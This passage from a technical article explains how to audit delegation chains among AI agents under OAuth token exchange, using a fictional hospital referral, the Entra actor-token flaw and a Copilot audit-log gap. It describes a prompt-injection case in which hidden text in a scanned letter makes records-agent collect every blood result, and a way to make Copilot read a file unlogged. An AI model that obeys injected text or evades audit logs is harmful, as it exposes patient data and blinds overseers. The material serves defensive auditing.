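Grasso recommends replacing such accounts, and treats a separate API key for each agent as a first step. Separate keys distinguish lab-agent from records-agent but still don't identify dr-rao.

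A shared role can have the same effect as a shared password. In AWS's example for the sales and finance staff, the agent reads a database with temporary credentials. AWS issues these separately for each request and limits them to the employee's department, which protects the data well. But every request uses the same role and session name, "agent-user-session". Unless an auditor can match the credentials to the request that created them, the log entries for the database will look alike for everyone in a department. Teleport, a vendor of access software, describes a similar problem with tools that run as small programs on AWS, where CloudTrail shows the program's role but not the person who triggered it.

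Google's agent identities are a partial remedy. According to Google Cloud, workloads do not share them by default, and other software cannot impersonate them. But if a hospital deletes lab-agent and deploys an identical replacement with the same name, the replacement receives a new identifier. The hospital then needs a dated list of identifiers to show auditors that both belonged to lab-agent.

A single product may switch between these arrangements. Gemini Cloud Assist helps administrators run their Google Cloud systems. When an administrator asks for something in its chat panel, Google Cloud records the action under the administrator's identity. When the assistant works in the background, it uses a dedicated service account. A test that covered only one of these modes would miss how actions in the other are recorded.

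### Actions that left no entry

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered a flaw in Microsoft Entra, later numbered CVE-2025-55241, that could have let an outsider act as any user in almost any organisation that relies on Entra. It had nothing to do with AI agents. It concerned undocumented "actor tokens", with which one Microsoft service, such as Exchange, acts for a person in another. Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, sets out what an affected organisation would have found in its own logs:

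| Event | Entry in the organisation's logs |
|---|---|
| Microsoft issues an actor token | None |
| The holder uses it to impersonate a user | None |
| The holder reads user details, security policies or the recovery keys of encrypted devices | None |
| The holder changes an account or a setting | Usually one, attributed to the impersonated administrator |

Azure AD Graph, the older programming interface that accepted the tokens, did not log individual requests, so reading data left no trace. Changes usually did leave an entry, but it paired the administrator's sign-in name with the service's display name, for example "Office 365 Exchange Online". Anyone who did not know what the mismatch meant would have concluded that a legitimate administrator had made the change.

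Mollema and two colleagues turned the mismatch into a search that other organisations could run. The search excludes group changes, because Exchange and some other services legitimately use actor tokens for those. Elastic publishes a similar detection rule and also cautions that some operations with these tokens are legitimate. Graeber's consent entry from May 2026 similarly pairs his own sign-in name with the display name "Azure ESTS Service", but it records an ordinary click on a consent screen. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate an entry but does not prove an attack.

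Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had deployed a fix worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August it also blocked the use of customers' credentials to obtain actor tokens for the older interface. It published the CVE on 4 September, saying that the vulnerability "requires no customer action to resolve", as quoted by SecurityWeek. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal telemetry.

The fix could not create log entries for earlier events. An auditor reviewing the first half of 2025 can truthfully write that the hospital's logs show no such access, but this is not evidence that none occurred, because the logs would not have recorded it. The only evidence either way is Microsoft's telemetry, which the hospital cannot inspect. Microsoft now offers a preview of a log that records token requests between its own services within an organisation. This covers part of what was missing in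 2025, though Microsoft does not present it as a remedy for this flaw. Mollema requested his token in his own test organisation, so any entry would have appeared there and not in the logs of the organisation he could have entered.

In August 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could summarise a file without the audit log showing that it had used the file. The gap was easy to come across, because the user only had to ask Copilot to leave out the link to the document. Microsoft fixed the fault that month and did not issue a CVE.

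An employee could have triggered this by accident, or on purpose if they were about to leave with confidential files. A tester who asked for the summary in the usual way would have found the expected entry and passed the system. Testers should ask for the same blood results in several ways, including a request for an answer without links, and compare the number of reads with the number of log entries. The test is worth repeating after each major platform update, since a vendor may not announce a logging fault or its repair.

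## Checking that a recorded chain really happened

A log can capture every action and still contain a false history. The signature on lab-agent's token shows that the hospital's authorization server issued the token and that nobody has altered it since. The signature also covers the names of the earlier agents, so a reader may forget that the server copied them without checking.

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya warned that a server may validate the subject token and the actor token separately, without checking that they belong to the same task, and then sign a record of a delegation that never took place. Chhaya worked from the text of the standard, with help from AI tools, and cited no live case except the Entra flaw, a parallel Chhaya later conceded was weak. But in a follow-up message in March, Chhaya (2026) reported knowing of no mainstream authorization server that checks the integrity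 of a delegation chain. An auditor should assume that nobody has checked a chain until the hospital shows otherwise.

Designers of these systems can miss the problem too. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's agents and the tools they reach through MCP, a common protocol. It calls the nested act claims a "complete, cryptographically bound delegation trail". The signature binds the names together, but it can't make the list complete or true. The same design includes a check that would help, in which the server confirms that the user's token was issued for the agent now exchanging it. According to the paper, the most common misconfiguration is checking for the gateway's name instead. The server then rejects legitimate requests, and a developer in a hurry may switch the check off, so the check is worth testing.

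### How a record can mislead

A false chain records a delegation that never took place. For example, lab-system's log might show that referral-agent passed work to records-agent when referral-agent never contacted it. Every signature is valid, and dr-rao appears to have started work that dr-rao knows nothing about.

A recorded chain can also be accurate but missing a hop. Impersonation causes this, as when records-agent was missing from the token because its developer left out the actor token. It also happens when a hop uses something other than a token. *AI Identity* argues that organisations that apply OAuth to agents unchanged either replay the user's token or hand out broad, fixed API keys, and lose accountability either way. Sweeney (2026), who is building a delegation product, describes shopping agents that visit many retail sites for one customer. Some sites can be accessed only with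 a session cookie, the value a browser stores to stay logged in, so the retailer can't see that an agent is involved.

*xChk* (2026) describes a platform in production use whose agents authenticate with API keys. Its records contain a delegation chain, but the customer's own integration software supplies it. The platform separately stores which agent is the parent of which. It uses those links to cancel an agent's descendants when someone deletes that agent, but not to build the chain. An auditor at such a customer should ask for the parent links and compare them with the chain.

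A recorded chain can change when a token passes from one organisation to another, as it did when the outside laboratory's server replaced dr-rao with hospital-user-8812 and dropped the agents. In McGuinness's profile, each organisation re-issues the token under its own control, so a change at that point need not be a fault. But the laboratory's server can't confirm that the hospital's server checked anything before signing. Prasad and colleagues propose rules for this step. The re-issuing server must preserve the chain, must not widen the authority, and may translate the principal's identifier only if it still refers to the same person. If the hospital has limited the token in a way that the laboratory's server can't interpret, the laboratory's server must keep the limit in force or refuse the request.

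The hardest case is a chain that really happened but carries an instruction the principal never gave. Suppose the patient's history includes a scanned letter with hidden text telling any AI that reads it to collect every blood result on file. Records-agent obeys and asks lab-agent for them. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in its data as a command. Every hop happened, and each party held the authority it passed on.

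Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization, and recommend keeping two maps of a task: one of who passed authority to whom, and one of where each piece of content came from and where it could go. The scanned letter appears only on the second map, so an auditor needs a record of what records-agent had read before 09:57. No token contains that information.

### Six checks, in order

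The checks rely on a delegation ledger, a list with one row for each handover. The hospital assembles each row from the authorization server's log of the exchange and the record that the delegating party wrote when it handed over the work. Prasad and colleagues expect a server to keep, for each exchange, references to the old and new tokens, the identity of the party that made the exchange, the audience and the time. The hospital should add the scope and the expiry time, which their list omits. Prasad and colleagues would keep the records for at least the life of the longest-lived token plus an audit window. Since these tokens last minutes, that minimum depends mostly on the audit window, which the hospital has to choose.

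An auditor should start from each action in lab-system's log and look for the matching chain, because starting from the chains would miss any read that had no chain.

```
For each exchange after the first:
  1 continuity  the party making the exchange = audience of the token it hands in
  2 narrowing   the new scope lies within the scope of the token handed in
  3 times       the exchange falls between that token's issue and its expiry

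For the chain as a whole:
  4 ledger      every handover has a row, and every agent in it is in the final token
  5 service     the service logged this action against this token
  6 trace       one identifier runs from the request to the action
```

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of hops | A false chain in which an agent used a token issued for another party | A continuous chain in which an agent chose a helper it should not have used |
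| Narrowing of scope | A hop that gained a permission the previous one lacked | Excess within the permission, such as fifteen years of results |
| Order of times | Use of an expired or cancelled token, and entries in an impossible order | A false chain put together within a few minutes |
| Delegation ledger | A hop lost through impersonation or at a border, and a handover that the delegating party never recorded | A false record written by a hijacked agent |
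| Service's own record | A read with no chain behind it, a recorded read that never happened, and unexpected extra uses of a token | Faults in the hops before the last one |
| Trace identifier | A chain that joins two separate tasks | An agent that copies the right identifier into the wrong work |

An injected instruction passes all six checks.

**Continuity** is the check most likely to raise false alarms. Chhaya gives the example of an agent that runs as many copies behind a load balancer. The token's audience is lab-agent, but the copy that presents it calls itself lab-agent-47. Unless the hospital has a list that links copies to agents, valid chains will fail the check. A token with several audiences causes the opposite problem, because any of them would pass. If a token has no audience, there is nothing to compare, so the auditor should record the hop as untestable. Continuity also can't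 show whether records-agent was entitled to involve lab-agent. *AgentCap* (2026), a design that gives agents signed permissions, has written rules on which types of agent may delegate to which. A hospital with such rules can test each hop against them at the same time.

Narrowing, the rule that each hop may carry only authority the previous hop already had (Asor, *Agent Delegation Chain*, 2026), needs its own check because token exchange does not enforce it. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a client may obtain a token whose permissions exceed what an intermediary in the chain held. The nested act claims hold only identities, as Liu and colleagues note, so the check has to compare the scopes in the ledger. It must use the permissions as they stood at the time of the handover, because an administrator may have changed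 them later. *AgentCap* saves a snapshot at each delegation for this purpose.

A formula for the narrowing rule in *xChk* treats an action as within scope if at least one party in the chain holds the permission. Under that formula alone, lab-agent could read the patient's history because referral-agent could. The platform's live check is stricter because it also compares the action with the agent's own permissions. A hospital writing its own rule should require every party in the chain to hold the permission.

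An agent's permissions can legitimately widen during a chain. For example, referral-agent gained permission to send the letter at 10:02:11 because dr-rao had just approved it. When this check fails, the auditor should look for a new approval before calling the wider permissions a fault.

**Times** are most reliable when they all come from the authorization server's clock. An earlier version of the proposal by Prasad and colleagues suggests that systems comparing a token's expiry with their own clocks should usually allow for a difference of up to 60 seconds. The hospital's hops were about a minute apart, so with that much tolerance an auditor could not tell from the agents' own records which hop came first. The auditor should also check whether any permission was cancelled before it was used, by comparing the time of each step with the server's record of cancellations. *AgentCap* checks for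 cancellations at every hop and never relies on a saved result.

The same agent sometimes appears twice in the ledger, which is not a fault if it made two exchanges. A sound chain shows only one path. Prasad and colleagues point out that a valid token does not rule out parallel branches, so records-agent might have sent the same request to a second agent. To find everything that followed from dr-rao's request, the auditor has to search the whole ledger for the request's trace identifier.

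An auditor can match lab-system's record to a particular token only if the service logs the token's unique identifier, a claim called jti. Many services log only the caller's name.

### A sound record and a faulty one

The ledger for the referral should look like this. T0 is dr-rao's token, and T1 to T3 are the tokens from the three exchanges. Every row has the trace identifier ref-20931.

| Time | Token handed in (audience) | Exchanged by | New token (audience) | Scope | Expires | Delegating party's record |
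|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:55:01 | T0 (hospital-auth) | referral-agent | T1 (records-agent) | history, labs | 10:10 | dr-rao's request to referral-agent |
| 09:56:01 | T1 (records-agent) | records-agent | T2 (lab-agent) | labs | 10:05 | referral-agent to records-agent |
| 09:57:01 | T2 (lab-agent) | lab-agent | T3 (lab-system) | labs | 10:00 | records-agent to lab-agent |

The recorded chain passes all six checks. Records-agent and lab-agent were each the audience of the token they exchanged. The audience of T0 is the authorization server, so the auditor checks the first row against the may_act claim, which names referral-agent. The scope narrows from "history, labs" to "labs" and stays there. Each exchange took place before the submitted token expired, and lab-agent's read at 09:58:00 falls within T3's lifetime. Each row has a matching record from the delegating party, and lab-system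 logged a read of patient 4471's results with T3.

Now suppose that dr-rao never asked for a referral that morning. At 09:50 dr-rao asked referral-agent only for a summary of some notes, and referral-agent got a token for summary-agent, another of the hospital's agents. The ledger contains these rows:

| Time | Token handed in (audience) | Exchanged by | New token (audience) | Scope | Expires | Delegating party's record | Trace |
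|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:50:12 | T0 (hospital-auth) | referral-agent | T5 (summary-agent) | history | 10:05 | dr-rao's request to referral-agent | ref-20925 |
| 09:56:01 | T5 (summary-agent) | records-agent | T6 (lab-agent) | labs | 10:05 | none | ref-20931 |
| 09:57:01 | T6 (lab-agent) | lab-agent | T7 (lab-system) | labs | 10:00 | records-agent to lab-agent | ref-20931 |

Lab-system receives a token with the same four names in the same order as before, and its signature is valid. The checks give these results:

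| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Fails. T5 had summary-agent as its audience, and records-agent exchanged it |
| Narrowing | Fails. T5 covered only the history, and T6 covers blood results |
| Times | Passes |
| Ledger | Fails. Referral-agent has no record of passing work to records-agent |
| Service | Passes. Lab-system logged the read on T7 |
| Trace | Fails. The identifier changes after the first row, and no request from dr-rao carries the new one |

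An auditor who looked only at lab-system's log and the order of the timestamps would have accepted this chain. The rows do not show the cause, which could be an attacker in control of records-agent or a programming error that made records-agent reuse a stored token. Either way, the auditor can report that the hospital's records attribute the read to a request that dr-rao did not make, and leave the cause to the investigation.

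### Reconciling a thousand actions

These checks are simple comparisons, so software can run them on every action. In this fictional example, lab-system logged 1,000 reads by agents last month and the hospital reconciled all of them. The last column shows the chance that a random sample of 60 reads would include at least one with that fault.

| Result | Reads | Share | Chance of appearing in a sample of 60 |
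|---|---|---|---|
| All six checks pass | 960 | 96% | |
| A hop is missing | 25 | 2.5% | 78% |
| No delegation record | 12 | 1.2% | 52% |
| Wrong trace identifier | 3 | 0.3% | 16% |

The hospital should first sort the faulty reads by agent and date. If all 25 reads with a missing hop passed through records-agent after a software update, the agent probably omitted the actor token. Ten of the 12 reads with no delegation record might fall within the half hour when the ledger was offline. The other two might have used an API key, in which case the hospital would need to find out why lab-agent still had one.

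The three reads with the wrong trace identifier need individual attention. They passed the other five checks, so the right agents handed work to one another in the right order, but part of the chain belongs to a different task. A programmer may have made a mistake with the identifiers, or authority that dr-rao gave for one patient may have been used for a read about another. The continuity check can't detect the second problem when the same agents handle both tasks. The hospital counted each read under only one failed check, so some of the 12 with no delegation record may have the wrong identifier too.

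An auditor who relied on a sample would probably never see these three. If a fault affects 0.3% of reads, each randomly chosen read has a 99.7% chance of being free of it. The chance that a sample of 60 contains at least one is therefore

```
1 - 0.997^60 = 0.16
```

or about 16%. Allowing for the fact that the auditor never picks the same read twice raises this only to 17%. A sample of 60 works well for common faults, since it has a 95% chance of catching one that affects 5% of reads. In this example it also has a 91% chance of finding some kind of fault, most likely a missing hop. The auditor would then report a configuration error and have no reason to suspect anything else. To have a 95% chance of finding one of the three wrong identifiers, the auditor would have to examine 631 of the 1,000 reads, and at that point it is easier to check them all.

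The checks can't detect an instruction that the principal never gave, so the 960 reads that passed still need human review. A reviewer has to compare what dr-rao asked for with what the agents did. Injected instructions may be as rare as wrong identifiers, so a random sample is a poor way to find them. Reviewers will do better to pick reads that returned unusually many results, or that came soon after an agent opened a document from outside the hospital.

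A hospital can ask its vendor to make a full monthly reconciliation one of its SOC 2 controls. The accountant can then sample the reconciliations instead of the individual actions, and test whether staff followed up on the exceptions.

### The working group's replies and the proposed fixes

Chhaya proposed three changes to the standard. The first would make may_act mandatory, so the server has to confirm that the principal's token allows the new actor. The second would link the fields in the chain, so the audience of each step must match the subject of the next. The third would require each server to issue a signed receipt for every exchange it performs.

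Ayesha Dissanayaka, who co-wrote the expired proposal for naming the first agent, agreed in a reply that the missing link between may_act and the actor token was a "structural blind spot", but objected to fixing the chain in advance. Listing every possible helper could make tokens very large, and the system could not substitute another trusted agent when one failed. Dissanayaka preferred a check at each handover. Before records-agent passed work to lab-agent, it would ask the authorization server for a token that only lab-agent could exchange. The server would then apply its policy, or notify dr-rao and wait for an answer.

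Chhaya supported this and argued for using both the audience check and may_act. The audience shows whether the server issued the token for this actor, and may_act shows whether the actor has permission to act for this principal. Without may_act, a hijacked agent might get the server to address a token to the wrong helper. Chhaya also noted that every handover needs a call to the server, which slows long chains and means that all delegation between agents stops if the server fails. The server must also repeat its checks whenever an agent renews a token, or the agent could keep working after the principal has withdrawn consent.

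Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services agreed that the standard's security section needs more guidance, but doubted that it needs more mandatory rules. In Lombardo's view, each server has to make its own risk decision about an exchange because agents choose their routes at run time. Lombardo wanted a standard way to record the chain, but in a separate document, partly because a chain also discloses past interactions.

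In reply, Chhaya narrowed the request, asking that the standard name the attacks and recommend that servers check the audience when a token has one. Chhaya wrote that implementers had missed the risk "because nobody told them to look", rather than weighing and accepting it. Lombardo's objection is a good one against a single rule for every server, but it has much less force against describing the weakness, which would leave each server free to decide.

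Lombardo and Chhaya suggested that the work belonged in Dissanayaka's proposal, but that draft had expired the day before Dissanayaka first replied. The audience check has since appeared in the June 2026 draft by Prasad and colleagues, which requires the server to confirm that whoever exchanges a token was its intended recipient. The server must also keep the same principal and task identifier throughout, and may add to the chain only at the end. Prasad and colleagues say the check reduces misuse but does not eliminate it. The check applies only where an organisation adopts one of their profiles. The draft expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it.

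A hospital can add the audience check to its own server now, since the token exchange standard doesn't prevent a server from being stricter. The check will break any agent that submits tokens issued for someone else, perhaps through an old shortcut nobody remembers, so the hospital should log failed checks for a few weeks before it starts refusing requests.

Chhaya gave receipts a lower priority because they would not stop a false chain at the moment of exchange. They would let someone outside the hospital check each step later without calling the hospital's server, which is useful in health care and finance. However, they make tokens larger. Two drafts have since developed the idea. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) lets a recipient check earlier hops without relying only on the server that issued the latest token. In *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026), each agent signs its own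 part in the chain.

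## Having each hop signed

In ordinary token exchange, the authorization server signs the whole token once. Lab-system can confirm that the hospital's server issued the list of agents, but not that records-agent chose to involve lab-agent or that lab-agent accepted the work.

Several proposals would add a signature for each hop, and they differ mainly in who signs. The authorization server, records-agent (which passed the work on) or lab-agent (which received it) could sign the 09:57 handover. A signature shows only that someone holding a particular key approved a particular text, so the choice of signer determines which keys an attacker must steal to fake a handover.

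### Records from the server and the delegating agent

Liu and colleagues propose a claim called delegation_chain, which sits beside act in the token and holds one record for each handover between agents.

| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| delegator_id | The agent passing work on | Required |
| delegatee_id | The agent receiving it | Required |
| delegation_timestamp | When the server authorised the handover | Required |
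| scope | The permissions passed on | Optional |
| delegated_policy | Machine-readable limits on those permissions | Optional |
| operation_summary | A short description for human readers | Optional |
| root_evidence_ref | A pointer to the person's original consent | Depends on how the organisation stores consent |
| delegator_signature | The delegating agent's signature | Recommended |
| as_signature | The authorization server's signature | Required |

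Unlike nested act claims, these records give the time of each hop and, optionally, its permissions and purpose.

The exchange also works differently. The delegating agent asks the server for a token and names the agent that will use it. At 09:56 referral-agent would request a token for records-agent, and at 09:57 records-agent would request one for lab-agent. The server checks that the requesting agent's token allows delegation, that the new scope lies within the old one, and that the receiving agent is genuine and active. Lab-system would then receive this, with identifiers shortened and clock times in place of the numeric timestamps:

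```
{
  "iss": "hospital-auth",
  "aud": "lab-system",
  "sub": "dr-rao",
  "scope": "labs",
  "act": { "sub": "lab-agent" },
  "delegation_chain": [
    {
      "delegator_id": "records-agent",
      "delegatee_id": "lab-agent",
      "delegation_timestamp": "09:57:01",
      "scope": "labs",
      "operation_summary": "Fetch blood results",
      "root_evidence_ref": "int-1",
      "delegator_signature": "(records-agent)",
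      "as_signature": "(hospital-auth)"
    },
    {
      "delegator_id": "referral-agent",
      "delegatee_id": "records-agent",
      "delegation_timestamp": "09:56:01",
      "scope": "history labs",
      "operation_summary": "Prepare patient history",
      "root_evidence_ref": "int-1",
      "delegator_signature": "(referral-agent)",
      "as_signature": "(hospital-auth)"
    }
  ]
}
```

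Neither record describes dr-rao's own request at 09:55. Only the sub field and the pointer to int-1, the interaction record of that request, lead back to the physician. Liu and colleagues say that the token from the user's first authorization has no chain, but they count the user's grant as a separate record when they describe an attack on a chain. Two developers could therefore reasonably differ on whether to give the grant its own record.

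### The continuity rule in version 00

The list runs from newest to oldest. In a sound chain, the agent that received work in an older record is therefore the agent that passed it on in the next newer one. With the records numbered from zero at the top, the correct comparison and the one printed in the draft are:

```
correct      record[i].delegatee_id = record[i-1].delegator_id
version 00   record[i].delegator_id = record[i-1].delegatee_id
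```

For the referral, the correct rule compares records-agent with records-agent and the chain passes, but the printed rule compares referral-agent with lab-agent and the chain fails. Software that follows the draft exactly would reject every ordinary chain like this one, including Liu and colleagues' own two-hop sample. Their explanation in words is right, but their checklist for implementers repeats the error. The printed formula would work for a list ordered from oldest to newest, which may explain the error.

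It also accepts some broken chains.

| Records, newest first | Version 00 | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| records-agent to lab-agent; referral-agent to records-agent | Rejects | Accepts |
| records-agent to lab-agent; lab-agent to billing-agent | Accepts | Rejects |
| lab-agent to records-agent; records-agent to lab-agent | Accepts | Accepts |
| records-agent to lab-agent | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare |

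In the second row, records-agent passed on authority that nobody had given it, which is the fault a continuity rule should catch. A developer who tests with a single handover, or with two agents passing work back and forth, will not notice anything wrong.

Liu and colleagues had not posted a later version by early July 2026, and version 00 expires on 8 December. Anyone building from the draft should check for version 01 and, if there is none, use the corrected comparison.

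### What those signatures cover

Both signatures in a record cover the same fields, from delegator_id to root_evidence_ref. They do not cover the principal, the service that the new token is for, or the neighbouring records. Only the server's signature on the whole token ties the records to dr-rao and fixes their order.

If records-agent signed a handover to lab-agent on dr-rao's behalf, a dishonest server could copy that record into a token for another physician a minute later, and both signatures would still be valid. Following the pointer to the original consent would reveal the copying, but the pointer is not always present. Checking the timestamp would only limit how long the record could be reused this way.

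The delegating agent's signature is also optional. Without it, the server's signature on each record adds little, because the same server has already signed the token. A hijacked server would leave the agent's signature out, so a hospital that wants protection against its own server has to make lab-system refuse records that lack it. The draft registers a new request field for the receiving agent's name, but none for sending the delegating agent's signature to the server, so two products might send it in incompatible ways.

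Liu and colleagues give two incompatible instructions for delegations that cross to an outside laboratory. In one passage, the recipient checks each record against the key of the server that issued it. In another, the receiving organisation's server re-signs the earlier records so that one key verifies them all. Under the second arrangement, lab-system would have the laboratory's assurance that the hospital had signed, but not the hospital's own signature.

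If any agent's identifier in the chain has been revoked, or its key has expired, the recipient must treat the whole chain as invalid. That rule is sensible at 09:58, when lab-system is deciding whether to release results. Six months later, the key of a short-lived agent will almost certainly have expired, and the same test would reject a good record. An auditor should instead check whether the keys were valid at the time of the read. For this, the hospital needs an archive of its agents' public keys and the dates on which they were valid.

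### Receipts from each server

In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), authorization servers still do the signing, but each hop gets its own signed receipt. The server that adds an agent to the chain signs a receipt recording that agent, the principal and the time. The token carries the receipts, newest first, and each contains a hash of the next older one.

The design is for chains that cross organisations. Suppose the outside laboratory ran lab-agent as well as lab-system. The token would then contain these receipts:

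```
receipt 0   laboratory-auth signs:  lab-agent,       hash of receipt 1
receipt 1   hospital-auth signs:    records-agent,   hash of receipt 2
receipt 2   hospital-auth signs:    referral-agent
```

The laboratory's server cannot forge the hospital's receipts, and if it removes or reorders one of them, a hash no longer matches. It can discard the inherited receipts and start a new series, but then no receipts cover the oldest hops, including the handover from the physician to the first agent, which is often the one an auditor cares about most. McGuinness therefore recommends introducing receipts first at the organisation where chains begin. A service can also require the server to state that there is one receipt for every agent visible in the token.

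Inside one hospital, where a single server signs both the token and every receipt, McGuinness concedes that receipts add overhead "without meaningful additional provenance".

Receipts would not expose the false chain in the faulty ledger. There, records-agent presented a token meant for summary-agent, and the server accepted it without checking the audience. The same server would also have signed a receipt for records-agent. The receipt has no field for the audience or the scope, so nobody could find the mismatch later by reading the receipts. They show which server signed for each agent's place in the chain, but not whether it checked the token properly first.

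A chain of receipts can also break when it passes from one organization to another. When the hospital's lab-agent swaps its grant for a laboratory token, the laboratory's server may replace dr-rao with hospital-user-8812. If a server changes the principal's identifier without adding an agent, it must drop the receipts, because the newest receipt has to name the same principal as the token. If it adds an agent in the same step, the older receipts may keep the old identifier, but then an attacker who controls one of the earlier servers could issue receipts for a different patient's physician and attach them to this chain. McGuinness offers no check within the token for this, so the laboratory needs a trusted list that matches hospital-user-8812 to dr-rao.

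Receipts can stop working when an agent renews its token. The newest receipt can record the identifier of the token it was first issued with, and a renewed token has a new identifier. A recipient must reject the receipts if the identifiers differ, unless somebody has configured it to trust the server that reissued the token. At a hospital with long-running agents, receipts could work for the first few minutes of each task and then stop.

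The hospital can store receipts in an audit file more safely than tokens, because a receipt gives no right of access, so nobody can use it to read patient data. Receipts expire too, but an auditor can still check the signature on an expired one if somebody has kept the server's public key.

### Proofs from the acting agent

With receipts, a dishonest server can still invent the participation of agents in its own organisation. McGuinness addresses this in the companion draft on actor-signed hop proofs, in which the agent that joins the chain signs for itself. Its proof names the agent, the principal, and the destination of the token it is asking for. The server may not issue a token for any destination that the agent has not named. In the referral, the proofs would contain:

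```
referral-agent signs:  for dr-rao, token for records-agent
records-agent signs:   for dr-rao, token for lab-agent,
                       hash of referral-agent's proof
lab-agent signs:       for dr-rao, token for lab-system,
                       hash of records-agent's proof
```

Each proof shows where its agent meant the work to go, so a reader can run the continuity check on the agents' own signatures. The faulty chain would look different:

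```
referral-agent signs:  for dr-rao, token for summary-agent
records-agent signs:   for dr-rao, token for lab-agent,
                       hash of referral-agent's proof
```

Referral-agent named summary-agent, but records-agent appeared instead. An auditor at the outside laboratory could see this mismatch from the token, without asking for the hospital's ledger. As with the ledger check, the auditor would need a list that matches destinations to agents.

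Records-agent might try to hide the mismatch by leaving out the earlier proof and starting a new series. The recipient can prevent this by requiring a proof for every agent. McGuinness states that the scheme offers no protection if the recipient accepts tokens without proofs, because a server could then invent a hop and omit its proof.

Proofs make key management harder than receipts do. Checking receipts requires the public keys of a few servers, but checking proofs requires a trusted source of keys for every agent, and there are usually far more agents than servers. The platform would have to create, publish and archive a key for every sub-agent, even one that exists for under a minute. Proofs can also be reused. An agent normally signs before the server has created the token, so the proof cannot identify that token, and somebody who obtains the proof could place it in another token for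 the same principal and destination. A short expiry time limits this risk.

### Six profiles

Prasad and colleagues separate the choice of who vouches for the chain from the choice of how much of it the next recipient sees. Combining the two gives six profiles.

| Lab-system sees | Server vouches | Agents also sign |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent so far | declared-full | verified-full |
| Some of the agents, in order, or none | declared-subset | verified-subset |
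| Only lab-agent | declared-actor-only | verified-actor-only |

A declared profile is reliable only if the server is honest. For this profile, Prasad and colleagues assume that no agent colludes with its own server, which excludes an attacker who controls both.

In a verified profile, each agent signs a "step proof" when it asks for a token. Lab-agent's proof under verified-full would contain:

```
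workflow         9f2c61... (random)
previous state   digest after records-agent's hop
principal        dr-rao
actors           referral-agent, records-agent, lab-agent
target           lab-system
signed at        09:57:01
```

The workflow identifier needs at least 122 random bits, so a serial number such as ref-20931 would not qualify. The server checks the proof, hashes it, and combines the result with the previous state, which is a hash that sums up everything accepted so far. This produces a new "commitment", which the server signs and puts in the token. The proof does not have to be sent with the token, and an auditor will need the server's copy.

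McGuinness's proofs, by contrast, travel in the token, which makes it larger but lets lab-system check them immediately. Under a verified profile, lab-system can check that the commitments follow on from one another, but it needs the stored proofs to tell what they commit to. Prasad and colleagues recommend that organisations keep the exact proof that the agent submitted, because a copy that differs by one character produces a different hash. If the hospital deletes the proofs, it can no longer tell what the commitments in old tokens refer to.

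The profiles would also lift the "informational only" rule for earlier actors. In a token that carries one of the profile names, the agents shown in act are authoritative, and lab-system may base access decisions on them. A hospital could then follow the rules and still have lab-system refuse any chain containing a billing agent, but only under a full-disclosure profile or another policy that shows lab-system the agents it needs to see.

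An agent joins the chain only when it acts towards another party, so a service that only receives a request does not appear. Prasad and colleagues add an optional acknowledgement, which the recipient signs to confirm that it accepted responsibility for a particular hop. If lab-system signed one at 09:58, the auditor would have evidence of the last step from the party that released the data.

### Hiding earlier agents and still proving the chain

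Receipts make it harder for a hospital to hide its internal systems from an outside laboratory. They may stay in audit logs long after the token has expired. Anyone who has the token and the servers' public keys can verify them, including people the hospital never intended to.

The hashes that make receipts hard to tamper with also make them hard to redact. If the hospital removes the receipt for records-agent, the hash in the next newer receipt no longer has anything to match. McGuinness therefore requires a server to pass on either every receipt in an existing series or none. The only other option is to begin the series later in the chain, which again leaves out the oldest hops.

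The verified profiles handle this better because the token holds only a digest of the evidence. Under verified-actor-only, each token names just the agent that is presenting it, and each agent signs the names it was shown plus its own:

| Party | Agents shown in the token it receives | Agents named in its proof |
|---|---|---|
| referral-agent | None | referral-agent |
| records-agent | referral-agent | referral-agent, records-agent |
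| lab-agent | records-agent | records-agent, lab-agent |
| lab-system | lab-agent | Signs no step proof |

Lab-system receives no information about referral-agent or records-agent. An auditor with all three proofs can still rebuild the chain, because each proof overlaps with the one before. Lab-agent never saw referral-agent, so its signature is not evidence about that agent. A finding that relies on the first hop therefore needs the first two proofs.

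The laboratory also gets some protection if it keeps the commitment from the token it received. If the hospital later produces an edited set of proofs, their hashes will not match the commitment. The laboratory cannot make the hospital produce the proofs, so the contract has to require it.

Verified-subset is riskier for an auditor because it lets the server show no agents. If records-agent's token had shown none, records-agent would have signed only its own name, and the overlap would be missing. Prasad and colleagues say the step proofs alone may then not be enough to rebuild the full chain. The hospital would also need its server's records.

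A few restrictions affect anyone choosing a profile:

- The choice lasts for the whole workflow. A hospital cannot start a referral under actor-only and switch to full disclosure when something looks suspicious at 09:57. It has to start a new workflow.
- The agent that requests a token can read it. The server therefore cannot use act to show lab-system a name that it needs to hide from lab-agent.
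- Omitted names mean nothing. A token under verified-subset that shows only lab-agent does not establish that lab-agent was the only agent, and recipients may not guess at the rest.

Auditors should therefore read the profile name before the list of agents, because the profile determines whether the list is a complete history or only part of one.

### Stolen keys and co-signed handovers

For the handover from records-agent to lab-agent, the designs call for these signatures:

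| Design | Who signs |
|---|---|
| Token exchange as it stands | The server, once for the whole token |
| delegation_chain | The server, and records-agent if the recipient insists |
| Actor receipts | The server that added lab-agent |
| Actor-signed proofs | Lab-agent, while records-agent's own proof names lab-agent as the destination |
| Verified profiles | Lab-agent, while records-agent's own proof names lab-agent as the target |
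| Co-signed graph | Records-agent and lab-agent |

The co-signed graph comes from *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the August 2026 paper on work that crosses organisations. According to the paper, if an attacker steals the key of a child (an agent that received work from another), only the co-signed graph rejects a new claim about who the parent was.

A thief who has lab-agent's key can sign a statement that billing-agent sent it the work. If readers require only the child's signature, they will accept the statement, and an investigator will start questioning the people who run billing-agent. If the parent must also sign the handover, the thief needs billing-agent's key too.

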